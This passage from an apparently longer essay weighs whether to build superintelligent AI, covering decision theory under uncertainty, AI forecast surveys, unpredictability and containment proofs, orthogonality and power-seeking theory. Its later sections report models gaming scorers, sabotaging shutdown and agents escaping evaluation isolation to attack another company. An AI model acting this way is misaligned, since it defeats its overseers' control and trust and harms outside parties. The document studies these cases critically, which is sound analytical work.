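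People can also choose policies when they cannot trace the effects of single acts. Nobody knows what will follow from one child learning to read, but societies where most people can read tend to do better in many ways. This approach helps less with superintelligence, because there are no earlier cases to learn from.

Cluelessness counts against optimism as much as pessimism. Someone who has no grounds for comparing the outcomes cannot share the Alberta Plan's confidence in the overall result, or justify building superintelligence by its consequences.

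### When the chance of disaster is uncertain

Suppose that building a superintelligent agent leads either to a good outcome worth +100 or to a bad one worth −1,000, and that not building it is worth 0. The numbers are invented, and the units could be anything. If *p* is the chance of the bad outcome, the expected value of building is

100 × (1 − *p*) − 1,000 × *p* = 100 − 1,100*p*.

Suppose the evidence shows only that *p* is between 2 and 20 per cent. Building is worth +78 if *p* is 2 per cent and −120 if it is 20 per cent. The sign changes where 1,100*p* equals 100, at about 9.1 per cent. The evidence narrows *p* considerably but doesn't settle whether building is better than not building, because *p* could be on either side of 9.1 per cent.

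Greaves suggests representing the beliefs of a person in this position with a set of probabilities instead of just one, and considers three rules for choosing. On a liberal rule, an option is permissible unless some other option is better on every probability in the set, so building and not building are both permissible. On a restrictive rule, an option is permissible only if no other option is better on any probability in the set, so neither is permissible, which is absurd if the person has to do one or the other. On the third rule, there is no fact about which options are permissible. Greaves thinks this rule best captures the discomfort people feel in complex cases, but it gives little help to someone who has to decide.

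A more cautious rule, which the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989, compares options by their lowest expected value. Under this rule, not building is the better choice, since 0 is higher than −120. The answer is clear, but it depends only on the worst end of the range, and someone who always used the rule would turn down many good bets. An orthodox Bayesian, who thinks a rational person always has one definite probability, would recommend settling on a best estimate and acting on it.

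The example also shows how two people can agree on the chance of disaster and still disagree about whether to build, because they value the outcomes differently. The break-even chance is the possible gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. If the bad outcome is worth −10,000, perhaps because it includes the loss of all future generations, the break-even chance falls to about 1 per cent, and every probability in the range counts against building. If the bad outcome is worth only −200, the break-even chance rises to a third, and every probability in the range favours building. Not building may also do harm. If people would die of diseases that the agent could have cured, so that not building is worth −20, the example's break-even chance rises to about 10.9 per cent.

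### Finding out first

Besides building and not building, there is often a third option, which is to learn more before deciding. Suppose the chance of the bad outcome is 10 per cent. Building without learning more is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000, or −10, slightly worse than not building. Now suppose a perfect test can show which outcome would follow, and running it reduces the payoff by 5. The builder runs the test and builds only if the result is good. Testing first is therefore worth 0.9 × 100 − 5, or 85.

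Testing is also the best option for any chance of disaster from 2 to 20 per cent. At 2 per cent it is worth 93, against 78 for building blind, and at 20 per cent it is worth 75, against 0 for not building. With these payoffs, another option is better only if the chance of disaster is below half a per cent or above 95 per cent. So a person who has no idea whether to build can still know that she should test first. In this case, ignorance about the consequences is a reason to test, which people overlook when they use the judgement claim to dismiss the question.

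Real tests are imperfect. If the test passes every good system but also half the bad ones, testing first is worth 90 − 50 − 5, or 35, which is still better than not building. If it passes every system, testing first is worth −15 and gives the builder false reassurance. A test is worth having only if some possible result would change what she does.

For some questions there may be no useful test. No experiment can show what superintelligent agents will have done to the world by the year 3000. An agent that can tell when people are testing it might behave well only then. The only way to find out what a system does may be to build it and let it act, but such a test carries some of the risk it is meant to measure. This has already happened on a small scale. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI revealed that its models had broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test without the researchers'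 knowledge, according to *Bloomberg* (Insider.gr, 2026), a Greek version of a Bloomberg article. A competitor may also go ahead while a company is still testing, so the value of a test depends partly on whether others will wait.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Even where people can learn the consequences from experience, they may learn them too late. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but can't yet foresee its harmful effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are visible, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. He gave the example of the car. Early in the 20th century, a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. By the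 time people understood congestion and pollution, they had built towns, jobs and daily lives around the car.

Collingridge expected forecasting to keep failing, so he proposed that people who have to decide in ignorance should choose options they can correct. A decision is easy to correct if mistakes show up quickly and cost little to fix. For example, a country that builds small power stations one at a time can stop when demand falls, while a country that has committed to a single huge station cannot get its money back. He also recommended keeping alternatives available so that nobody comes to depend entirely on one technology.

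Being able to correct a mistake can be as valuable as knowing the outcome in advance. In the example with a 10 per cent chance of the bad outcome, if people could notice the mistake and undo it, reducing the loss from 1,000 to 50, building would be worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50, or 85, the same as with the perfect test. It would remain worthwhile unless the chance of the bad outcome were above two thirds, so nobody would need to estimate that chance very precisely.

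Waiting to see how things turn out and then correcting mistakes doesn't work for steps that people cannot take back. Extinction is the obvious case. If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, it cannot recall the copies. If agents become able to prevent people from switching them off, correcting the mistake requires the agents' cooperation. Succession might also be irreversible, even if it went smoothly. People have to judge such steps in advance, with whatever evidence they have.

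Collingridge's dilemma also applies to ordinary technologies. It is a generalisation from cases, not a law, and people do sometimes change entrenched technologies at great expense. But AI may be hard both to assess early and to change later, because its capabilities are difficult to predict and companies are adopting it fast.

### The record of AI forecasts

The right width for the range of probabilities depends partly on how well people can forecast AI. The Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in 2022 in which specialists and *superforecasters* (generalists with an excellent record of prediction) answered questions about AI and other risks. On average, the superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.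 The institute checked the short-term answers that year and found no sign that the more accurate forecasters had been more or less worried about long-term risk.

The institute has since set up a standing panel, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Every month it surveys computer scientists, economists, people in the technology industry and others. It also surveys members of the public. In spring 2026, assuming that artificial general intelligence arrives this century, the panel's median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The definition required AI to outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute also said in 2026 that recent results on standard tests of AI systems suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

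The best-known detailed forecast, *AI 2027*, erred in the other direction by overestimating the speed of progress. Published by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in April 2025, it describes month by month how AI companies might automate their own research and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. In early 2026 its writers graded its predictions for 2025. They estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the forecast speed, while most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule. The assessment was their own, but the predictions were specific enough to be proved wrong. The scenario was closer to what happened than many of the cautious forecasts from 2022, though its predictions for 2025 were made only months in advance.

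Experts disagree more about developments further in the future. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study in which participants estimated the probability that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20 per cent among specialists in forecasting AI and 8 per cent among superforecasters.

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the longest series of surveys of AI researchers. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (2026) gives the results of the fourth round. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the project invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023, and about a tenth replied. They answered in December 2024, before many recent advances, and researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented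 because those companies now publish less.

The median date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042 in this one. But when researchers were asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, their median answer was 2098, 56 years later. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close together, and many researchers cannot have had a settled forecast. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends reporting a range, and for an earlier round it suggested a 20 per cent chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80 per cent chance by 2103. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports that past forecasters have tended to put human-level AI about 15 to 25 years away whenever they were asked, though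 the data are limited. The new median of 18 years fits that pattern, unlike the 2016 median of 45 years.

The surveys have also asked how good or bad the result would be. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in 2016 researchers divided 100 per cent probability among five long-run outcomes of machines that outperform people at everything. The median answers were 20 per cent for "extremely good", 25 for good on balance, 20 for neutral, 10 for bad on balance and 5 for "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. (Medians for separate outcomes need not add up to 100.) In 2023, about 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad one.

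Respondents in the latest round estimated the chance that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity. According to Portfolio, the average was 18.3 per cent and the median was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave a chance of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent. Researchers' estimates therefore span a wider range than the invented 2 to 20 per cent, and their median is very close to the invented break-even point.

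Wording affects these answers too. In 2023, three versions of the question had a median of 5 per cent and one had a median of 10 per cent, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The version with the 10 per cent median covered only extinction or a loss of power that results from people failing to control AI, which can't be more likely than extinction or a loss of power caused by AI in any way. Different people answered each version, so they didn't necessarily contradict themselves, but a difference of 5 percentage points is enough to change the decision in the worked example.

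Other surveys use "catastrophe" to mean something much smaller. In an MIT study published in June 2026, 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. Losses of over 100 billion US dollars were enough to count, and a single severe hurricane can cost that much. The world could suffer several such catastrophes and still be better off with AI than without it.

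The institute had a similar problem with its panel. It reported a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, but readers of *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel, objected that nobody had asked the experts for that probability. The experts had predicted what share of the panel would eventually choose "rapid" as the best description of progress. The institute corrected its wording after the objection.

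Forecasts of dates and test scores can be checked within a few years, but a 10 per cent forecast of extinction can't be checked this way, because survival would not refute it and extinction would leave nobody to confirm it. The surveys are therefore better evidence of how uncertain researchers are than of how large the danger is.

Despite that uncertainty, 72 per cent of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed wanted more research on AI safety. They disagreed about which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, with 34 per cent choosing a faster pace, 29 per cent the current one and 34 per cent a slower one. These are roughly the answers one would expect from people in the position of the builder in the worked example, who cannot tell whether to go ahead but has good reason to find out more.

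## What can be predicted about an agent more intelligent than ourselves

Surveys record when researchers expect highly capable machines, but judging the consequences also requires some idea of what those machines would do. Vinge, who met this problem as a novelist, doubted that people could predict it. When he tried to write about a human with artificially amplified intelligence, the editor John Campbell replied, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else", according to a passage reprinted in LessWrong's *Vingean uncertainty*. An author cannot give a character a better plan than the author can think of.

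A writer can portray a character who thinks faster than a human by spending a week on a reply that the character gives in a second. In his 1993 essay on the singularity, Vinge called a mind that is merely faster than a human one weakly superhuman. He thought strong superhumanity would be much harder to imagine, and asked whether a dog's mind, running very fast for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. He said science-fiction writers increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future".

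Vinge nevertheless predicted in the same essay that progress would speed up, that a superintelligence would find a way out of confinement, and that competition would favour machines with fewer safety rules.

### Moves and results

Chess helps to show how he could consistently do both. In the Elo rating system, a player rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, of

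1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

A chess player rated 400 Elo points above her opponent has an expected score of about 0.91, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. A spectator who knows only the ratings can predict the result fairly well, but in most positions she could not reliably name the stronger player's next move. If she always could, she could play just as well herself. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* applies this to Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers had to give up knowing its exact moves to build something that played better than they did, but they still knew it would try to win.

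In a thought experiment from LessWrong, an observer assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those probabilities. Her forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, yet she expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. She should suspect that a move she thought unlikely is better than she realised if Deep Blue makes it, but a blunder if RandomBlue does. She is confident about the result because she knows how Deep Blue chooses its moves.

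We can confidently predict that the stronger player will win only when the gap in ability is large. Arbital's *Deep Blue* notes that Kasparov won the first match against Deep Blue, in 1996, by 4–2. A player rated 100 points above an opponent has an expected score of only 0.64.

Prediction is easier in chess than elsewhere because everyone agrees on what counts as winning. An engineer who is unsure which goal her agent has acquired cannot use that goal to predict results. Even if she knows the goal, she can predict only the outcomes it concerns. Someone who is sure that White will win still can't say whether White's queen will survive. Similarly, one might be confident that a superintelligent agent would eliminate a disease if that were its goal, but have no idea what else it would change in the process.

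### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turned Vinge's argument into a short proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. She could then make the same decisions herself.
3. So she would be as intelligent as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so nobody can predict its decisions accurately.

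The third step needs more support. Anyone with a copy of a chess program can usually predict its moves by running the copy, without becoming a better player. People can also predict some of an expert's decisions without sharing the expertise. For example, a patient with a familiar infection may expect the doctor to prescribe the usual antibiotic. The proof makes it hard to believe that an unaided person could predict every decision of a superintelligence, but it does not show how many she could predict.

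Yampolskiy accepts most of this. He claims only that people cannot predict specific actions "precisely and consistently", and he allows that statistical predictions can do better than chance. He infers that AI can be made safer but never perfectly safe. People can still judge whether to board an aeroplane, although the same is true of aeroplanes.

His paper includes replies from people who think more can be predicted. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that people could use economic reasoning to predict some of the behaviour of competing superintelligent agents, and that anyone who knew the values of the agents' creators could predict much of what the agents would do. The physicist Michael Nielsen proposed starting with what the laws of physics rule out. His approach is sound but limited, because people can rule out only what the physics they know forbids. People of the tenth century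 could not have contained people of the twentieth, even though both had the same kind of brain, because the later people knew facts about the world that the earlier ones did not.

### What no checking program can do

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that no computer program can correctly determine, for every program and every input, whether running that program would harm humans. If such a checker existed, a controller could use it to block the harmful runs and allow the others.

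The proof relies on Alan Turing's result from 1936 about the *halting problem*. Turing showed that no single procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose a perfect harm checker exists.
2. Take any program *T* with any input *I*, and write a new program that runs *T* on *I* in isolation and then, if *T* ever stops, does something harmful.
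3. The new program harms people if and only if *T* stops.
4. So the harm checker, applied to the new program, would reveal whether *T* stops.
5. Since *T* and *I* could be anything, the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

The proof is valid, and it doesn't depend on anything specific to harm. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved a similar result for every property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. Alfonseca and colleagues infer that people may not even be able to tell when a superintelligent machine has arrived.

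The title of the Max Planck Society's press release about the result, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, goes well beyond the theorem. The paper is more careful, comparing containment to other problems that no algorithm fully solves, such as checking source code, and concluding that in the best case people will have to accept some small chance of error. It also notes that people run billions of programs on their phones and computers without any proof that the programs are safe.

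### What the proof leaves open for one program

The theorem rules out a procedure that works for every program, but a particular program may still be provably safe. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable, and engineers have proved important properties of whole operating systems.

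The halting problem can arise even for a single fixed program, if that program will run anything it is given. A universal Turing machine, for example, can simulate every other program, and no procedure can determine for every input whether it will stop. Alfonseca and colleagues therefore assume that a superintelligence could simulate any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world. CSER replies that engineers could design an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, since the problems people want solved are not arbitrary. I find this reply convincing in principle, but designers would have to accept the restriction, and companies already sell agents that write and run their own code.

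Engineers can also use a weaker checker. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* defines a control strategy as one that blocks every harmful run and allows every harmless one. If engineers give up the second requirement, they can use a checker that sometimes reaches no verdict, and block every program it cannot prove safe. No theorem rules this out, since even a checker that blocks every program would meet the first requirement. The practical question is how many useful programs a better checker would allow.

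People can work out what some particular programs will do, but the *busy beaver* problem shows how hard this can be. The problem asks how long the simplest programs of a given size can run before they stop, and no single procedure can answer it for every size. In 2021, Alfonseca and colleagues noted that about 40 programs with five internal states were still unresolved. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) settled the five-state case, giving the first new value in over 40 years. It lists 181,385,789 programs, determines whether each one stops, and uses a proof-checking program to prove that the longest finite run takes 47,176,870 steps. Each five-state program is a table of only ten instructions, far smaller than a large language model, which has billions of adjustable numbers.

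In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo, Máximo and colleagues recommend building AI from parts already proved safe instead of trying to verify a finished system. If a network always stops and takes inputs of fixed length, engineers could in principle check every input. But even 100 bits, about twelve characters of text, allow 2^100 inputs, and checking a billion of them per second would take some 40 trillion years. A faster method is to pass each output through a judge, a program that replaces unacceptable outputs with a harmless one. This guarantees that every output satisfies the judge, but someone still has to write a judge that captures what people value. The guarantee is also weaker when a model runs in a loop as an agent, because individually acceptable outputs may add up to something unacceptable. The published version, *Machines that halt resolve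 the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), keeps the main proposal, that AI systems should always stop after a finite number of steps.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) argues from the halting problem that perfect alignment is unattainable for sufficiently general systems, and proposes letting agents with different goals keep one another in check. Its experiments measured how easily language models changed their opinions while debating ethical questions, so they do not test this claim. Even if perfect alignment is impossible, people rarely need a guarantee of perfection to judge that one design is safer than another.

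The more serious obstacle to prediction is practical. CSER concedes that complex programs may have unintended consequences even when it is mathematically possible to foresee them. *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025) describes AI as "more akin to something grown than something made". Nobody can yet determine a large model's goals by inspecting its parameters, so predictions about its behaviour must rely on tests or general theory.

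### Intelligence and goals

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives three ways to predict what a superintelligent agent would want. If its designers know how to give it a stable goal, it will pursue that goal. If they create it by copying a human brain, it may inherit human motives. And if nobody knows its final goal, we may still be able to predict what it would want as a means, because some things are useful for almost any goal.

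The third method is needed because, according to Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. A superintelligent agent might want to cure diseases, count grains of sand or make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple mind may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an agent with a strong desire to be unintelligent might not stay intelligent for long.

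The usual objection to the orthogonality thesis is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would see that counting sand is pointless, or that killing people is wrong, and would change its behaviour. This requires that moral facts exist, that great intelligence is enough to discover them, and that discovering them motivates the agent strongly enough to override whatever else it wants. Bostrom thinks the thesis holds even if moral facts exist. He cites David Hume's view that beliefs don't motivate action without a desire, but he doesn't rely on it, since an agent might have other desires that outweigh any motivation from its moral beliefs, just as a skilled fraudster may understand why fraud is wrong and still commit it.

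Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction and planning, which he also separates from rationality in a richer sense. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on any other day. This preference may be irrational, but the man could be excellent at planning his week around it. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics 1*, a defence of the thesis, considers "efficiency" a better word for this skill.

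The thesis is therefore partly true by definition. Someone who counts moral wisdom as part of intelligence can reject Bostrom's wording, but would then have to show that the systems companies are building will be intelligent in that sense. McCarthy's definition, which Sutton uses, is as narrow as Bostrom's.

The orthogonality thesis is also only about which agents are possible, not how likely they are. Systems that learn from human writing might tend to pick up human values as they become more capable. That tendency would be consistent with the thesis, and it would be good news if it lasted.

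### Common means to different ends

*Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that agents with very different final goals tend to seek the same means. Stephen Omohundro argued for it in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He expected advanced AI systems to try to improve themselves, protect themselves, preserve their goals and acquire resources, unless designers counteracted these tendencies. Bostrom agrees with the main idea but dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He points out that people have no drive to file tax returns, but most file them because not filing would interfere with almost everything else they want.

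An agent that wants something to happen in the future has a reason to preserve itself, because it can usually do more to bring that about if it still exists then. It also has a reason to prevent changes to its goal, because it would probably stop working towards the present goal if that goal changed. Bostrom lists exceptions. For instance, an agent might deliberately adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others will make deals with it. An agent that can copy itself may also care little about whether any particular copy survives.

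These predictions are about what reasons an agent will have. Whether it acts on those reasons depends on whether it notices them, has stronger reasons not to, and chooses its actions by their consequences. Bostrom expects more intelligent agents to be better at noticing such reasons.

### The power-seeking theorem

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues consider an agent that moves between states and receives a reward in each. They measure a state's power by how much reward the agent could get from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. They prove that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep more options open, which often means avoiding being switched off.

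Suppose an agent can choose to end up switched off or running in room A, B or C. There are 24 ways to rank these four end states from best to worst, and each state comes top in six of them, so a room comes top in 18. If every ranking is equally likely, three goals in four favour staying on. With nine rooms, the share would be nine in ten.

The result depends on treating the rankings as equally likely, but designers don't pick goals at random. If they made "off" the best state for nine agents in ten, only one in ten would have a reason to stay on. They might also fail systematically, so that "off" is best for fewer than one in four.

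The example also assumes that resisting shutdown carries no risk. Suppose the value of each state is a random number between 0 and 1, and an agent that resists succeeds only half the time and otherwise ends up with 0. The share of goals that favour resisting then falls to 37.5 per cent, from 75 per cent for an agent certain to succeed. A weak agent may therefore have good reason to comply when a stronger agent with the same goal does not, so the good behaviour of weak agents is poor evidence of how strong ones will behave.

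The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested the wider thesis with decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He found that agents with randomly chosen desires would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve their desires and give them more choices later. He did not find a similar bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that the biases he did find support the prediction of catastrophe only weakly.

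In *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024), David Thorstad argues that the theorems do not establish that intelligent agents would be dangerous. An agent may not pursue power even if power would help it achieve its goal, and it may pursue some power without pursuing enough to disempower humanity. Keeping options open counts as power in the theorems' sense, which includes harmless acts such as carrying an umbrella.

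Turner himself has warned against reading too much into the theorem. It applies to optimal policies, which get the most reward possible and which training does not generally produce. In a 2022 essay he argued that reward shapes an agent's habits of thought and need not become the agent's goal. A later paper with Prasad Tadepalli drops the assumption of optimality and requires only that the same decision procedure could as easily have been directed at other goals. This covers more kinds of agent, but it still doesn't establish which goals training will produce.

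### The predictions and the record

Older evidence supports a simpler prediction, that a machine will pursue the goal it has been given even where this differs from what people meant. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned of this with the story of a magic monkey's paw that grants wishes literally. Clark recalls that in 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for its score. The agent never finished the race. It went round in circles hitting the same high-scoring target, crashing and catching fire.

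METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found more sophisticated cheating in 2025. OpenAI's model o3 cheated in about 30 per cent of its runs on one set of research tasks and in under 1 per cent on another set, apparently because it could see how METR would score its work in the first. When asked for a faster program in one task, o3 instead found the answer that the scoring software had already computed, and returned that answer as its own. METR asked o3 ten times whether this was what the user wanted, and it answered no every time. Misunderstanding is therefore not a good explanation for the cheating, though a model's answers about itself are weak evidence of why it acted.

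Palisade Research, another nonprofit, tested self-preservation more directly in 2025. It gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that their computer would shut down before they had finished. o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When Palisade told it to allow the shutdown, the number fell to 7. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions were ambiguous, and found that o3 complied once they made clear that the shutdown took priority over the problems. But Palisade later found that some other models interfered despite explicit instructions. The behaviour fits Bostrom's argument, since a model that has been shut down cannot finish its problems, but a habit of finishing tasks would also produce it.

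The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was far more serious. The agents were taking part in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation and were supposed to be isolated from one another. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to the agents four days later. According to METR's independent investigation, published in August, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying more to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked than to steal the answers.

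The general type of behaviour was predictable. Agents trying to improve a score looked for information and access that might help, and went beyond the limits people had set. Omohundro and Bostrom had described this reasoning years before such agents existed. But their theory did not predict the target, the date or the message board, and it doesn't explain why some 500 agents stayed out, since they had much the same reason to join if they all had the same goal. METR's account of the motive provides no evidence that the agents wanted to survive, keep their goals or hold power for long.

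Omohundro also predicted that advanced systems would guard against "counterfeit utility", meaning signs of success without the success itself, because an agent that really wants something has no use for a fake. This prediction fits less well, since a model that tampers with its own scoring seems to do the opposite. One could reply that the model wanted the score all along, but almost any behaviour can fit the theory if we infer the agent's goal from that behaviour afterwards.

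There are several other explanations of the break-in. Training may have rewarded the agents for exploiting weaknesses in their tests until doing so became a habit. A cybersecurity evaluation asks agents to break into systems, and these agents may have continued beyond the limits of the exercise. They may have imitated hackers they had read about, or followed one another once a few had started. The 700 participants are therefore not 700 independent confirmations of a theory, especially if they followed one another. Poor isolation explains how the attack was possible, but not why the agents attempted it.

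Researchers could separate some of these explanations by changing what the agents stand to gain. An agent that seeks access as a means should stop when access no longer improves its score, and should switch to another method if that works better, while an agent acting out of habit should often carry on. New training might remove a habit, but an agent that seeks access as a means would have a reason to do so again whenever access was useful for its goal, and a more intelligent agent would be better at noticing when it was.

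## The argument that more intelligent successors are inevitable

The choice claim is that people cannot prevent the creation of superintelligent agents. If it is true, even knowing exactly what such agents would do would not help people decide whether to create them. Sutton defends the claim with a four-step argument, and the founders of a company that aims to automate all work defend a broader version by appealing to the history of invention.

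### What "inevitable" can mean

An event is inevitable, in the sense that matters to whether humans can choose the outcome, if nothing people are able to do would prevent it. An event can be very likely without being inevitable in this sense. Someone in Paris will almost certainly buy bread tomorrow, but only because many Parisians will choose to. Similarly, a 98 per cent chance that companies will build superintelligent agents might only reflect how much they want to.

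Claims of inevitability also differ in strength. The weakest is that superintelligent agents will arise eventually. A stronger claim is that they will arise by about a given date. Another is that they will take a given form, such as machines that replace workers instead of helping them. Someone can be sure of either the date or the form while having no idea of the other.

Claims about dates are the easiest to check, and several have failed. The historian Henry Adams started from the doubling rate of coal output, and by 1909 he was predicting that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, as Fisher and Severini recount. The inventor Ray Kurzweil extrapolates from computer chips to technology as a whole, and expects human and machine intelligence to merge in the mid-2040s. Theodore Modis, a persistent critic of Kurzweil, replies that growth under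 competition levels off in an S-shaped curve. But Modis's forecasts have failed too. In 2005 he fitted such a curve to internet use and expected it to settle at about 72 per cent, but use in the United States has since reached about 92 per cent.

The blog post *technological inevitability* (Understanding Society, 2008) draws on Thomas Hughes's history of electrification to argue that the same scientific discoveries could have led to several different systems of machines. Chicago and London both got electric light, but through different systems. In the early 20th century, one large company came to supply most of Chicago, while London had dozens of small suppliers with different voltages and frequencies, largely because of how each city was governed.

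The choice claim, that different decisions would have led to the same result, does not depend on whether people have free will. If the laws of physics and the early state of the universe fixed everything that came after, they also fixed every human decision, including any decision to ban superintelligence and any effect of the ban. AI would then be inevitable only in the sense that every event is. Someone who thinks physics fixes everything can still reject the choice claim, because she may think a ban would work if governments passed one. It is also possible to believe in free will and accept the claim, since people can be free and still lack the power to prevent something.

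### Sutton's four premises

Sutton put his argument to Patel roughly as follows:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single dominant point of view, and people do not agree on how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

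He concluded that succession to AIs or augmented humans is inevitable. He said all four steps seem "clear and sure to happen", and Patel agreed with them.

An argument with four likely premises can still be fairly doubtful. If each premise has a 90 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. Raising that to 90 per cent would require a chance of over 97 per cent for each premise. These figures apply only to the argument. Succession could still happen if a premise were false, for example if a world government decided to hand over power.

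Humanity has no unified government today, but Sutton's argument also requires that it will not get one in time, and that without one people cannot jointly refrain from building superintelligence. A ban would require those able to build it to agree on that one point, not on how to run the world. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on very little in 1963, but that year they agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Sutton is right that disunity makes restraint difficult, since a ban has to hold everywhere for as long as the danger lasts, while a builder has to succeed only once. But he assumes that research has unlimited time to succeed and that politics will stay as it is.

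The premise that researchers will figure out how intelligence works has strong support, because brains are physical objects and evolution produced them without understanding anything. Philosophers such as John Searle have doubted that a machine could be intelligent in the full sense, and Fisher and Severini think no scientific proof will settle the matter. It hardly needs settling under McCarthy's definition, because a machine that is good enough at achieving its goals could gain power whether or not it understands anything in Searle's sense.

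Companies already build capable systems without understanding intelligence, so they could build superintelligence before anyone has a theory of intelligence. This would strengthen Sutton's conclusion that more intelligent successors are inevitable, but undercut his hope that their makers will understand them.

Research may also get harder. Fisher and Severini cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that research productivity halves about every 13 years. At that rate, researchers 52 years from now would need sixteen times today's effort to make progress at today's pace. This could long delay an understanding of intelligence, but would prevent one only if people became unwilling or unable to pay for the work.

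Nobody has found a reason why human intelligence should be the upper limit. Computers don't have to fit through a birth canal or run on about 20 watts, as human brains do. Sutton gave Patel some evidence that machines can go further, saying that AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, improved on AlphaGo by learning only from experience, without human knowledge. A program that learns from results can overtake its makers because, unlike one that copies people, it isn't limited to human examples.

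Go makes this kind of learning easy, because a computer can play millions of games and the winner is always clear. The economist Daron Acemoglu, whom Fisher and Severini quote, expects AI to do no better than people without good information about the desired outcome, since it will then learn mainly from what people do. Management might be an example, because the results of a decision can take years to appear and depend partly on luck. Superintelligence in nearly all intellectual work could therefore take much longer than superintelligence in games and mathematics, though this is a reason to expect delay rather than a permanent limit. Researchers could also decide to stop at human level, and Sutton's only reason for ruling this out seems to be that nobody can make all of them stop.

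The last premise, that the most intelligent will gain power, is the weakest. Humans have power over chimpanzees, which are stronger but less intelligent. But among humans, power depends much less on intelligence. Intelligence helps people gain power, but so do inheritance, luck and the loyalty of others, and the best scientists seldom run their countries.

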